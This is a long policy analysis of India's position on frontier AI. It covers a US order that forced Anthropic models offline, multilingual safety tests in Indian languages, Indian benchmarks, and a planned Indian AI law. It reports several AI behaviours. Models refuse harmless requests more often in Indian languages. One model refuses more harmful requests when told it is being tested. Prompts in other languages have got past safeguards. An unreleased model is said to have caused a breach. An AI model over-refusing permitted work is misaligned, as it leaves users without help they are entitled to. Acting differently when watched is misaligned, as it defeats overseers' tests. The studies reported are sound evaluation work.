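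Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) reports in *Explained* that the US directive suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not enforce this for only some users, so it shut both models down worldwide. The company said it had not received details of the national-security concern, but believed the concern came from a narrow way around the models' safeguards.

On 27 June, Business Today's *US eases block on Anthropic’s Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the US government had allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 to key cyber defenders. The decision did not mention Fable 5, the version for ordinary subscribers.

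Indian companies using Fable 5 lost access to it for 19 days. The damage was probably limited, because the model had been available only briefly and few companies can have built much on it. The same order against a model that Indian banks had used for two years would be far more disruptive. India accounted for 5.8 per cent of Anthropic's customer base in 2025, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T.

Hosting the models in India would not have prevented the shutdown. Anthropic now serves Indian customers from Amazon data centres in India, which helps with data localisation, but the US directive depended on a user's nationality, not on where the computers were.

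Indians were also lucky that Americans lost access to the models too. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have cut off only foreigners. Washington would then have had fewer complaints from American businesses and less reason to lift the order quickly.

Some customers found substitutes. The AI start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. An Indian company could also switch to a Chinese open model, and if it downloaded the model and ran it on its own machines, a later US order could not cut off its access. The company would still have to check the model's security and how well it works in its own product.

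### The December statement on cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps a payment private and lets a phone check that it is connected to the real bank. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first.

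The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. Like the US government, they see no immediate threat to the public. They also say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards by mid-2027.

Withholding the details protects Indians from criminals who might use them, but it also prevents Indian defenders from knowing which systems to repair first. Britain's cybersecurity agency received a US briefing and confirmed that the discovery was valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). It is unclear whether India's CERT-In received a briefing.

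The closest thing to an Indian response was MeitY's explanation for its late consultation paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times described the delay in the context of global concerns over AI and encryption, but that is weak evidence of what the ministry thought about the discovery.

India had done some useful preparation. In July 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau, CERT-In published a paper on preparing for quantum computers and guidelines on keeping a "cryptographic bill of materials", an inventory of the cryptography in an organisation's software. A bank with a complete inventory could quickly find every system that uses a particular algorithm once that algorithm is known to be weak. It could also begin moving to the post-quantum standards immediately, without knowing what the American companies had found.

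### Tighter limits or wider access

The main argument for restricting models like Mythos is that it gives software makers time to fix flaws before attackers can use the models to find them. CERT-In warns that AI already lets people with little skill launch sophisticated attacks, and a public release would give those people a much better tool. Small Indian hospitals and cooperative banks that install fixes late would be among the easiest targets. Giving more organisations access also increases the risk, because each one has accounts that someone could steal.

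But Anthropic's foreign partners have little reason to check software that only Indians use. Apple will not find a flaw in a state government's land-records system, so the people who run that system need a good model themselves or help from someone who has one. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company's business depends on openly shared AI, but it had also just been attacked, and commercial safeguards had shut it out during the attack.

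The value of restricting the model depends on how soon attackers get a comparable tool. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If that is right, restriction delays attackers by months rather than years, and a country that is still waiting for access during those months gains little from the delay. If OpenAI is wrong, keeping the model among a few careful organisations could protect India for much longer. Either way, it makes sense to give vetted defenders access before the public. Project Glasswing does this, and India objects to how long CERT-In had to wait.

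The Hugging Face incident also shows that some limits would not reduce India's access to the strongest models. The model mainly responsible had never been released, so no restriction on customers could have prevented the incident, but stronger isolation and monitoring inside OpenAI might have. India can therefore ask for strict controls on how developers test dangerous models while also asking for wider access to them for defensive use.

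Srikanth Velamakanni's condition that safety rules must not cut India off from frontier models is harder to meet. Anthropic could promise Indian hospitals and banks uninterrupted access, but it could not keep that promise if a US export order prohibited it. Only the US government could agree to exempt Indian defenders from such an order or to warn them before they lose access.

India can prepare for another withdrawal without anyone's permission. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model that they can run on their own machines, and to check it before an attack happens. The RBI could require large banks to do this, and CERT-In could help smaller organisations that lack the computers or staff. CERT-In now has Mythos, so it could also run Mythos and the war room's substitutes on the same Indian software and count the serious flaws that only Mythos finds. This would replace the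 estimate of 60 to 70 per cent with a measurement of what India would lose without Mythos.

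## AI safety testing in Indian languages

PTI's speakers also cited India's many languages as a reason for a separate framework. This is the easiest of their reasons to check, because researchers can send a model the same request in English and in Telugu and compare the answers. If a model that is safe in English is less safe in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil or the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use every day, English-only safety tests don't show how safe it is for most Indians.

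A model fails if it helps with a request it should refuse, such as a request to write a fraudulent loan message, or if it refuses a harmless one, such as a question about a vaccine. Amit Khanna's demand for AI that works reliably in vernacular languages covers both failures.

### Why safety may not carry over from English

Developers train a model on large amounts of text and then train it to refuse harmful requests. English dominates both stages. It often makes up more than 90 per cent of the training data, according to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026). The training data may therefore include thousands of English requests for help with a scam and hardly any in Kannada. Some of what a model learns in English usually carries over to other languages, because models represent similar meanings in similar ways across languages, but developers can't know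 how much without testing.

A simpler explanation would be that models cannot properly read Indian scripts. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) ran 5,000 prompts through two standard tokenizers, which split text into pieces for a model, and found no unrecognised pieces. The models in their study use different tokenizers, so this result makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

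The tests can also be at fault, because researchers usually write them in English and then translate them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by several countries' AI safety institutes. Some of the Telugu prompts had been translated from Japanese through English and still asked about people in Japan. One model garbled a student's name and school into "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School", then declined to give out private information, which looks like a safe answer even though the model had not understood the question.

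Translation also loses slang, mixed-language speech, and religious and political references, as Gaikwad (2026) points out in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, adds that a test can only find the harms its makers listed. An American team may list racist insults but leave out caste-based ones.

Messages that mix languages are probably the hardest case. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives the example of a woman who writes to a chatbot in a mix of Hindi and English, all in Roman letters. Her husband sometimes hits her, she does not want him jailed, and she asks how to stay safe. A good answer depends on understanding both languages and knowing what help she can get in India. Garg and colleagues cite earlier work in which models treated the same content differently when users switched languages mid-sentence, but their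 own prompts each kept to one language. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used only native scripts. The results of both studies may therefore not hold for the way many Indians type.

### Harmful answers and wrongful refusals

Four studies from 2026 tested models in Indian languages. All of them used another AI model to score the answers, and human checking varied widely.

| Study | Indian languages | Models | Prompts | Human check on the scorer |
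|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada | 4 open-weight | 199 harmful and 200 harmless per language | One native speaker per Indian language reviewed 320 labels |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 12, counting Urdu and Nepali | 10, open-weight and commercial | 500 per language, 125 of them harmless | 18 bilingual reviewers checked 5 per cent of answers |
| Gaikwad | Hindi, Bengali | 1 small open-weight | 75 harmful per language | None |
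| Vij and colleagues | Telugu | 2 open-weight | Over 6,000 translated prompts across nine languages | One native Telugu speaker |

Garg and colleagues at BITS Pilani, an engineering university, provide the best comparison with English. On average, the four models they tested refused 78 per cent of harmful requests in English and 75 per cent in the Indian languages. The average difference is small because large differences in opposite directions partly cancel out.

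Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 80.9 per cent of harmful requests in English but only 63.8 per cent in Kannada. Google's Gemma-3-27B refused more of them in Kannada, 93.0 per cent compared with 71.9 per cent in English. At least part of this difference came from a general tendency to refuse requests in Kannada, since Gemma also refused 14.5 per cent of harmless requests in Kannada, compared with 1.0 per cent in English.

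Sarvam-M, which Sarvam AI built on a French model, was much more consistent across languages, refusing 82.4 per cent of harmful requests in English and between 76.9 and 80.4 per cent in the five Indian languages. Sarvam's additional training may explain this, but Garg and colleagues did not test the original French model.

Wrongful refusals were more consistent, with every model refusing harmless requests more often in every Indian language than in English. Together, the four models refused about 1.6 per cent of harmless requests in English and 6.9 per cent in the Indian languages. This is the failure most likely to affect ordinary users, who never ask for anything harmful. For example, a farmer who asks about pesticide storage in Telugu is more likely to get a refusal than one who asks in English.

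Gaikwad found a clearer gap in harmful answers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but it gave seven to the same prompts in Hindi and eight in Bengali. Most of the Hindi failures came from prompts that included background text. The sample is small, a program translated the prompts, and nobody checked the scorer, so the exact rates are not very reliable. But across all five non-English languages Gaikwad tested, including Swahili and Yoruba, the model gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts, and the difference from English is very unlikely to be chance.

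The problem used to be far worse. Gaikwad cites a 2023 study in which requests in other languages got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 model 79 per cent of the time. Developers have clearly improved since then, though the tests differ too much for a precise comparison.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, who work at Oracle in the United States, give no overall English rate, but they found that models differed widely. xAI's Grok-3 gave unsafe answers to about 1 per cent of prompts across the 12 languages, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.6 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 20.7 per cent, and a small, older Qwen model to 49.5 per cent. Another small model, Mistral-7B, refused 61.6 per cent of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

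In the headline result, a model's answers to the same prompt got the same safety label in all 12 languages only 12.8 per cent of the time. The rate can be this low even when the labels are mostly consistent. If each language independently had an 84 per cent chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would match only about 12 per cent of the time. The scorer's mistakes also reduce the number of matches, and its agreement with the human reviewers was decent but far from perfect.

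Hindi and Marathi had more safe answers, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and more answers that the scorer could not clearly classify. A company that tests its chatbot only in Hindi would therefore be testing it in one of the easier Indian languages.

### Caste, religion and Aadhaar

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote prompts about South Asian subjects, including caste, religion, health myths and politics, and native speakers translated them for meaning instead of word for word. Models were most cautious with political and religious prompts, and over 60 per cent of the answers to them were unsafe or refusals. The label for one question about caste superiority was unsafe in English and Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi.

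*Inspect India Evals* (2026), an open set of tests for Indian conditions, shows that a test's subject can matter more than its language. All five models in the study refused every harmful request in every Indian language tested, but they did very differently on scenarios involving Aadhaar, UPI and DigiLocker, the government's digital document wallet.

| Model | Safe handling of Indian digital services |
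|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 per cent |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 100 per cent |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 60 per cent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 per cent |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 20 per cent |

All the scores are multiples of 20, which suggests the test used very few scenarios. The study calls for a larger sample of multilingual prompts, and the ranking could change with one. But a buyer who saw only the perfect refusal scores would have had no reason to expect problems with Aadhaar. Translating a foreign test more carefully would not have revealed them, because someone first had to know that the test should cover Aadhaar.

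### From percentage points to unsafe answers

Garg and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B refused 80.9 per cent of harmful requests in English and 66.8 per cent in Telugu.

If one query in a thousand were harmful, a million queries would include 1,000 harmful ones. The model would answer 191 of them in English instead of refusing, and 332 in Telugu. This difference of 14.1 percentage points amounts to 141 more unsafe answers per million queries in Telugu. If one query in a hundred were harmful, there would be 1,410 more.

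The result also depends on the scorer. The table shows what happens to the 141 if the scorer makes mistakes.

| Assumption | Unsafe answers in English | Unsafe answers in Telugu | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer is always right | 191 | 332 | 141 |
| A tenth of Telugu "refusals" were really unsafe answers | 191 | 399 | 208 |
| A tenth of "refusals" in both languages were really unsafe answers | 272 | 399 | 127 |
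| A tenth of Telugu "unsafe answers" were really harmless | 191 | 299 | 108 |

A scoring mistake confined to Telugu changes the gap between the two languages by a quarter or a half, while one that affects both equally hardly changes it, so researchers need to check the scorer separately in each language.

The Telugu reviewer in this study rejected 68 of 320 labels. In every case the scorer had recorded a refusal where the reviewer saw the model comply, which is the most worrying kind of mistake. Judging from the study's agreement statistics, the scorer had recorded about 150 refusals in that sample, so the reviewer rejected nearly half of them. That rate can't be applied to the whole study, because four prompts produced 46 of the 68 disagreements and half the prompts in the sample were harmless. But the true Telugu gap is probably larger than 141.

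Garg and colleagues also had a second AI model, GPT-6 Luna, check the scorer. The two models agreed on 93.9 per cent of Telugu labels, while the human reviewer agreed with the scorer on only 78.8 per cent. Two AI scorers can make the same mistakes in Telugu, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

The study mainly examined how a model behaves when told that it is taking a safety test. With that notice in the prompt, Qwen3-32B's refusal rate rose to 91.5 per cent in English and 85.9 per cent in Telugu. The gap in the example would shrink from 141 unsafe answers to 56. Real tests seldom include such a notice, but a model may recognise one from its style. An Indian regulator who relied on recognisable tests could miss much of the gap between English and Telugu that users experience.

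### The joint test by safety institutes

Vij and colleagues describe the closest thing to an official international measurement. Singapore's safety institute led the test, and institutes or government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards.

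Human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Answers in other languages generally scored slightly lower than those in English, within about 10 to 15 per cent. Privacy was a surprising exception, with English scoring below several other languages. These averages suggest that safeguards are moderately weaker outside English.

Testing went much less smoothly in Telugu, the only Indian language included. One model replied to more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English, and some answers were so incoherent that the reviewer marked them harmless. The scorer and the reviewer disagreed on 15.0 per cent of Telugu answers, the highest rate of any language except Japanese.

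Across the languages, disagreements most often arose when a model opened with a warning and then gave harmful details, and the scorer accepted the answer. One request concerned a deepfake advertisement made without the spokesperson's permission. Both models refused it in English. In Telugu, one of them listed the steps and added a short note on ethics, and the scorer passed the answer.

India did not take part in the testing, and Canada's institute handled Telugu, with a single native speaker editing the translations and judging the answers. A Telugu speaker in Canada can judge the language well, but applying Indian law is harder. Canada's institute also reviewed the Cantonese answers under Canadian law and found that some prompts about misuse no longer made sense. A request to identify a foetus's sex from a scan would raise a similar problem, because this is legal in Canada but prohibited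 in India.

Joining such a test would help India but would not give it control over how the test is run. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined Kenya's part in the same exercise. Kenyan reviewers judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the analysis, while Singapore ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures, and the study found no record that it had a right to repeat the test.

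The network later tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) lists the same countries, again without India.

### Has India produced a safety benchmark?

Mayank Vatsa complained in October that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark". He added that no models use benchmarks developed independently in India, Business Standard reported. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks, with a scoring method, that measures how often a model behaves unsafely. Several projects meet or nearly meet that definition.

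| Project | Made by | What it offers | Known link to a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Matrix (2024) | AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras | Harmful prompts in a public collection of training data | None |
| Samiksha (2026) | Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an American non-profit | Evaluations for India, launched at the February summit | CIP announced it together with benchmarks made with Anthropic |
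| IndicSafe (2026) | Two researchers at Oracle in the United States | 6,000 public prompts in 12 languages | The researchers tested Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI models themselves |
| Voice of India (2026) | AI4Bharat and Josh Talks AI | A testing platform that includes safety and cultural appropriateness | None |
| The BITS Pilani test (2026) | Garg and colleagues | Prompts in six languages and 47,880 scored answers | None |

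Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) reported that Voice of India launched on 4 August, two months before Vatsa spoke. In July, *marking benchmarks*, an article in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, reported that AI4Bharat was also preparing a set of benchmarks for safety and ability in India, due soon. Other Indian tests do not cover safety. For example, BharatBench measures how well models handle Indian languages and culture, according to Krutrim's *Introducing BharatBench*.

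Vatsa's statement was too sweeping if taken literally, because Indian researchers had built safety tests, or at least most of the parts for them. His complaint is easier to defend if he meant that India lacks an established benchmark that Indians designed from the start and that developers routinely use. Voice of India covers many subjects, and its launch does not show that anyone relies on its safety results. The BITS Pilani researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus to translate AI4Bharat's English prompts, so even this Indian test depended on translation by an American model.

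His point about use is the stronger one, because a benchmark improves a model only if someone who can retrain it takes notice of the results. Samiksha has the clearest connection to a frontier developer, and an American organisation launched it.

### Could the developers test for themselves?

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still see no need for an Indian framework, because developers can test models before release and retrain any that fail. If Gemma refused too many harmless Kannada questions, an Indian regulator could only complain, but Google could fix the fault for every Indian customer at once.

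Results from the best commercial models offer some support for this view. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests of harmful requests in seven languages, including Hindi. The model gave harmless responses 97.84 per cent of the time overall, with minimal differences between languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also found a low rate of unsafe answers when they tested the earlier Claude model in 12 languages.

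The academic studies also tested weaker models than the best ones available in late 2026. Garg and colleagues used only open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion parameters and switched off reasoning in those that had it. Their results apply best to a start-up that downloads a cheap model and runs it on its own systems. The danger may be lower than they suggest for a bank that pays for the strongest model.

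*IndicGuard* (2026) trained safety filters, which check requests and answers separately from the main model, for ten Indian languages. The filters correctly classified between 83.6 and 85.1 per cent of user requests, depending on the language, compared with 86.4 per cent in English. This suggests that ordinary engineering can bring accuracy in Indian languages close to that in English, although even the English filter misclassified about one request in seven.

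Hindi was the only Indian language in the Mythos Preview test, and evidence from Pattnayak and Chowdhuri suggests that it is one of the easier ones. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives its models scores of 95.4 to 99.2 per cent for ability in Bengali, but a model can give a harmful answer in excellent Bengali.

A model's manner can also vary. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations and found that the values Claude expressed varied with the language. Hindi answers tended towards emotional warmth and English answers towards accuracy and precision, according to Business Today's *Anthropic study puts Hindi among Claude's warmest languages* (2026). This is not a safety failure, and Hindi speakers may want warmth, but someone asking whether they can afford a loan also needs precise figures.

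Developers also have to know what to look for. Gaikwad compares English-based safety tests with pulse oximeters, finger clips that measure blood oxygen. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. More tests on light-skinned people would not have revealed the error.

Gaikwad argues that companies can fix problems after release only if somebody reports them. Incident databases rely heavily on English-language news, so engineers may never hear about a fraud that spreads in Odia. The argument is persuasive, but it supports hiring Indian testers, which a developer could do without any national framework.

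A shared Indian benchmark would let buyers compare developers' results, which they cannot do when each developer chooses its own languages and prompts. It could require a separate score for each language, cover caste and Aadhaar, and include speech that mixes languages. Indian researchers could publish some of the prompts and keep the rest secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass. The safety institute would be the obvious body to run the benchmark, but a university could start it.

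Safety testing in Indian languages would need to start with a few of them. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) recommended Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu and Tamil for future safety benchmarks, because they have the most speakers and models handle them fairly well. That choice makes results easier to interpret but leaves out languages where models may be least safe. For example, models did worse in Odia than in Malayalam or Assamese, although Odia has more speakers. Adding Odia early would show whether results from the five larger languages make models look safer than they are.

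Testers would also have to repeat the test for each new model. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models.

Gaikwad's whole test took about two hours on a laptop. Paying enough native speakers to check the answers would cost far more than running the prompts. The Telugu results show the problem with relying on only one native speaker to check answers.

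## India's planned AI law and the choice between voluntary and binding rules

No law in India requires a developer to test a model in Telugu, or any other language, before selling it there. India has no general AI law, and its only binding AI-specific rules apply to platforms that handle synthetic content, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*. The government said in October 2026 that it wanted an AI law, but two months later it still had not published the consultation paper that would start the process.

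### How the government changed its position

The governance guidelines of November 2025 rejected a separate AI law for now. A month later S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said that India already had many laws and that he preferred to avoid a new one "unless you absolutely have to," as Rediff's *AI Regulation* reported. On 19 December the government told the upper house of parliament that existing laws and sector regulators could adequately govern AI, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

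Some lawyers disagreed, including the cyber-law specialist Pavan Duggal. In May 2026 he said that the summit, the platform rules and the guidelines were not enough and that India needed a dedicated law, according to New Kerala's *India needs dedicated AI law as current legal framework inadequate* (2026). The first official hint of a change came in June from IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw. He suggested that AI might need new rules and said the government was discussing them with industry, exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* reported. Nadkarni thought this contradicted the earlier position and wondered whether the new provisions would simply go into a long-planned revision of the Information Technology Act.

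On 3 July Krishnan said it was time to look at separate AI regulation. He said existing law had coped with early worries such as deepfakes, but an "additional regulation or law may be needed" (DT Next's *Roll out of separate AI law in offing, says Krishnan*). Asked about timing, he said officials could draft a bill but he could not comment on when it would come out, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation*. On 9 July he said the ministry would begin talking to interested groups and drafting.

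Krishnan gave one reason for the shift in an interview later that month. According to Prokerala, he said that the United States, which had been the loudest voice against AI regulation, was now regulating access to certain frontier models. He spoke less than three weeks after Washington let Anthropic restore the models it had withdrawn. The American order was a security measure about who may use a model, so it is an odd precedent for a law meant to protect Indian borrowers and voters. But it did weaken the argument that India would be out of step if it regulated. Krishnan added that drafting such a law was challenging and would take some time.

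The most specific account of what the ministry was considering is second-hand. *India's Emerging AI Law* (2026), published by the exam-preparation site Anantam IAS, summarises an Indian Express report of 22 July that MeitY was examining a standalone statute. The open questions were how much an AI agent may do on its own, whether a company needs a person's consent to synthesise their face or voice, who is liable for a model's mistakes, and how companies could test high-impact products in sandboxes. The report did not include a draft bill.

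On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. On 23 October, at a conference in New Delhi, he said that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation. He was less specific about the paper's timing, saying only that it would appear in the coming weeks. EconoTimes noted that he didn't explain what had changed the government's mind.

### What the consultation paper is to cover

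Vaishnaw's broad list of subjects includes safety and security, a "human-first" approach, training for workers, inclusion and limits on harm, according to Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026). Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) adds deepfakes, and Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* adds psychological risks.

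Some of these subjects are easier to legislate than others. Parliament can require a company to report an incident within six hours and fine it if it doesn't, but a statute can do little to ensure that workers learn new trades. Vaishnaw also repeated that governing AI would require the techno-legal approach as well as legislation, with industry taking primary responsibility. The eventual law could therefore be quite limited.

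Companies still know almost nothing about how the law would affect them. The government has not said whether it would bind model developers, the companies that use their models, government departments or all of these. It also has not named a regulator, a penalty or the level of risk at which a duty would begin. In his October speech, Vaishnaw listed banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but he proposed no duties for them.

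Vaishnaw had promised the paper within a month, by 8 November. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that it was late and that MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models. That excuse is only partly reasonable. A paper written in October would have had no question about the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December, but that announcement came four weeks after the deadline, so it can hardly explain why the ministry missed it. The ministry also didn't need to wait for settled answers, because it uses a consultation paper to ask questions.

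Ordinary slowness may be an equally good explanation. A government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and said the second would follow by February. The second paper was still unwritten by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### The dispute over self-regulation

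Nasscom chairman Srikanth Velamakanni called self-regulation "necessary but woefully insufficient", according to Business Standard's version of the PTI report. He wanted binding rules in areas such as transparency and incident reporting. The speakers in the PTI report disagreed on this point, and according to Rediff's summary, many favoured a mix of voluntary and binding measures.

Amlan Mohanty, one of the guidelines' lead authors, makes the fullest Indian case for voluntary measures in a paper on self-regulation, which he wrote for an AI centre at IIT Madras after interviewing more than a dozen experts. His reasons overlap with those in the guidelines, but he adds that companies know the technology better than officials do, and that self-regulation frees regulators to focus on the riskiest uses. He told DW that India's approach gives developers more freedom to innovate than the EU's strict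 obligations do.

To give companies a reason to join, Mohanty suggests making participation a condition of government contracts and IndiaAI Mission funding. That would put pressure on an Indian start-up that depends on the Mission's subsidised chips. Google and OpenAI don't need those chips, so they could ignore the condition unless they wanted government contracts. The incentive would therefore work best on the companies least able to cause a catastrophe. It is also hard to reconcile with Mohanty's own definition, under which companies must be free to opt in without coercion.

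Like PTI's speakers, his interviewees disagreed about whether rules should be binding. Some accepted self-regulation even for high-risk uses, while others insisted on binding rules for those uses. Policymakers wanted companies to adapt global AI principles to Indian society, but people from industry said this was hard in practice. That difficulty complicates the October call, in which people from industry asked for the same adaptation.

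Others in the industry want the government to keep its middle course. Sandip Patel, who runs IBM in India, praised the country for regulating AI without stifling investment, in IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026). In the same interview he promoted IBM's software for governing AI, which sells better when companies have some rules to follow. Amit Sheth of the Indian AI Research Organisation thinks the American model poses high risks to society and the European one reduces innovation, according to The Pioneer's *India adopting pragmatic approach to regulate AI*.

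Critics reply that the guidelines already put innovation first. Tech Policy Press' *What it will take for India's new AI governance guidelines to work* argues that the principle of "innovation over restraint" could leave the safeguards with little effect, because companies would certify themselves.

India already had its own voluntary commitment when Velamakanni asked for one. At the February summit, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket joined global frontier companies in making the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, Greater Kashmir reported. In the first, the companies promised to produce anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, to help policymakers. MeitY could learn from this that many farmers ask chatbots about pesticides, but the commitment wouldn't require anyone to report that a chatbot had given a farmer dangerous advice.

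### Drugs, aircraft and AI

Velamakanni's best evidence for binding rules was that strong, technically competent regulators had made medicines and flying safer "without stopping innovation." The comparison applies to only some of what those regulators do.

Before a company can sell a new drug, it has to show in trials that the drug helps people with a particular condition at a particular dose, and that the benefit outweighs the side effects. Researchers compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't. The tablets later sold in pharmacies have the same composition as those tested.

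Aircraft makers load a wing to one and a half times the greatest force it is expected to meet in service. American and European rules aim to limit the odds of a failure that would destroy a large airliner to roughly one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers calculate those odds from the known failure rates of separate parts and their backups, rather than by flying billions of test hours.

An AI model is much harder to assess. A lending assistant has no single use, because borrowers can ask it anything, and its supplier may change the model the month after approval. Engineers also can't calculate its failure rate from its parts, since a model's billions of parameters don't have separate, known functions, so they have to test the whole system and count the failures.

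Showing that harmful answers are very rare takes a large number of test conversations. If none of 3,000 realistic test conversations goes wrong, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000. An assistant that handles a million conversations a month could still give up to 1,000 harmful answers. To be equally confident of no more than about one a month, the tester would need around three million conversations without a failure. The test conversations would also have to resemble real ones, and the model would have to behave the same way in both. Qwen3-32B, however, refused many more harmful Telugu requests when the prompt said it was taking a safety test.

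An Indian regulator couldn't certify a general-purpose model as safe the way it approves a medicine. But it could require some measurements before release, such as refusal rates in each major language or scores on hacking tasks, and let buyers see the results.

The methods drug and aviation regulators use after approval transfer better to AI. Drug makers have to report serious side effects, and independent investigators examine plane crashes. Regulators can withdraw a medicine or ground a fleet if the reports are serious enough. These methods don't require regulators to predict every failure in advance, and they fit Velamakanni's request for mandatory incident reports.

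Both industries also show that effective regulation depends on good inspection. The US aviation authority had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety checking on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2025 more than 20 children died in Madhya Pradesh after taking a cough syrup contaminated with a toxic industrial chemical, although India had a drug law and laboratories know how to test for that chemical. Under an AI law, Indian officials would have to find faults for which no test that reliable exists yet.

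### How companies kept their earlier promises

By 2024, sixteen companies had made eight voluntary AI commitments to the White House, including outside testing before release and protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. These companies included five of the six signatories of the 2026 accord. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, with eleven companies scoring zero.

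These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored badly. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether a silent company kept its promise. The White House accord has the same weakness because its audits go only to the companies' own boards.

Promises with deadlines are easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI produced a draft that month and said it would finish it within three months, but took until August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, in March 2025 and published the first safety report on it about three weeks later. Both companies delivered late, and the only consequence was bad publicity.

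This record is better than the critics' worst fears but well short of compliance. It suggests that India could rely on voluntary promises for things that companies do anyway, but would need a legal duty for anything expensive or embarrassing, such as reporting their own failures.

### The same rules for foreign and Indian models

Ganesh Gopalan of Gnani.ai told PTI that the same rules should apply to global frontier models and Indian ones, because Indian AI companies compete with global firms for the same customers. An Indian voice start-up that had to pay for safety tests in ten languages would lose customers to an American rival that didn't.

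India can fairly easily claim legal power over a foreign developer. The Information Technology Act already applies to breaches committed abroad if they involve a computer in India. The data protection act covers foreign companies that process personal data to offer goods or services to people in India. The single AI framework that Aryan described in April would extend this reach to developers of large language models.

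Enforcement is harder. The government can block a service, as it did with TikTok in 2020, but blocking a frontier model would cut Indians off from it, which Velamakanni wants to avoid. Developers know this, so the threat isn't very credible. A better method is to require each developer to have a representative in India who answers for the company. Large social media platforms already have to employ a compliance officer who lives in India.

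The other way is through Indian customers. Under the RBI's outsourcing rules, a bank's contract with an IT supplier must let the bank and the RBI audit the supplier's work. The RBI could also require banks to use only models whose developers give notice of changes and report failures. If every large bank asked for the same clause, a developer would have to accept it or give up Indian banks as customers.

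Neither method works well for open-weight models. A Chinese developer that puts a model online for free may have no office, customers or contracts in India. The law could then bind only the Indian company that downloads and runs the model. Even if the rules were formally equal, that company would have to do the developer's share of the testing and would be left with most of the work.

Equal rules also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. Suppose that audits and tests cost any developer Rs 2 crore a year. That is 5 per cent of a start-up's revenue of Rs 40 crore, but 0.002 per cent of a foreign developer's revenue of Rs 1 lakh crore (about 11 billion US dollars). The figures are invented, but any fixed cost has this effect, so the level playing field Gopalan asked for might favour Google.

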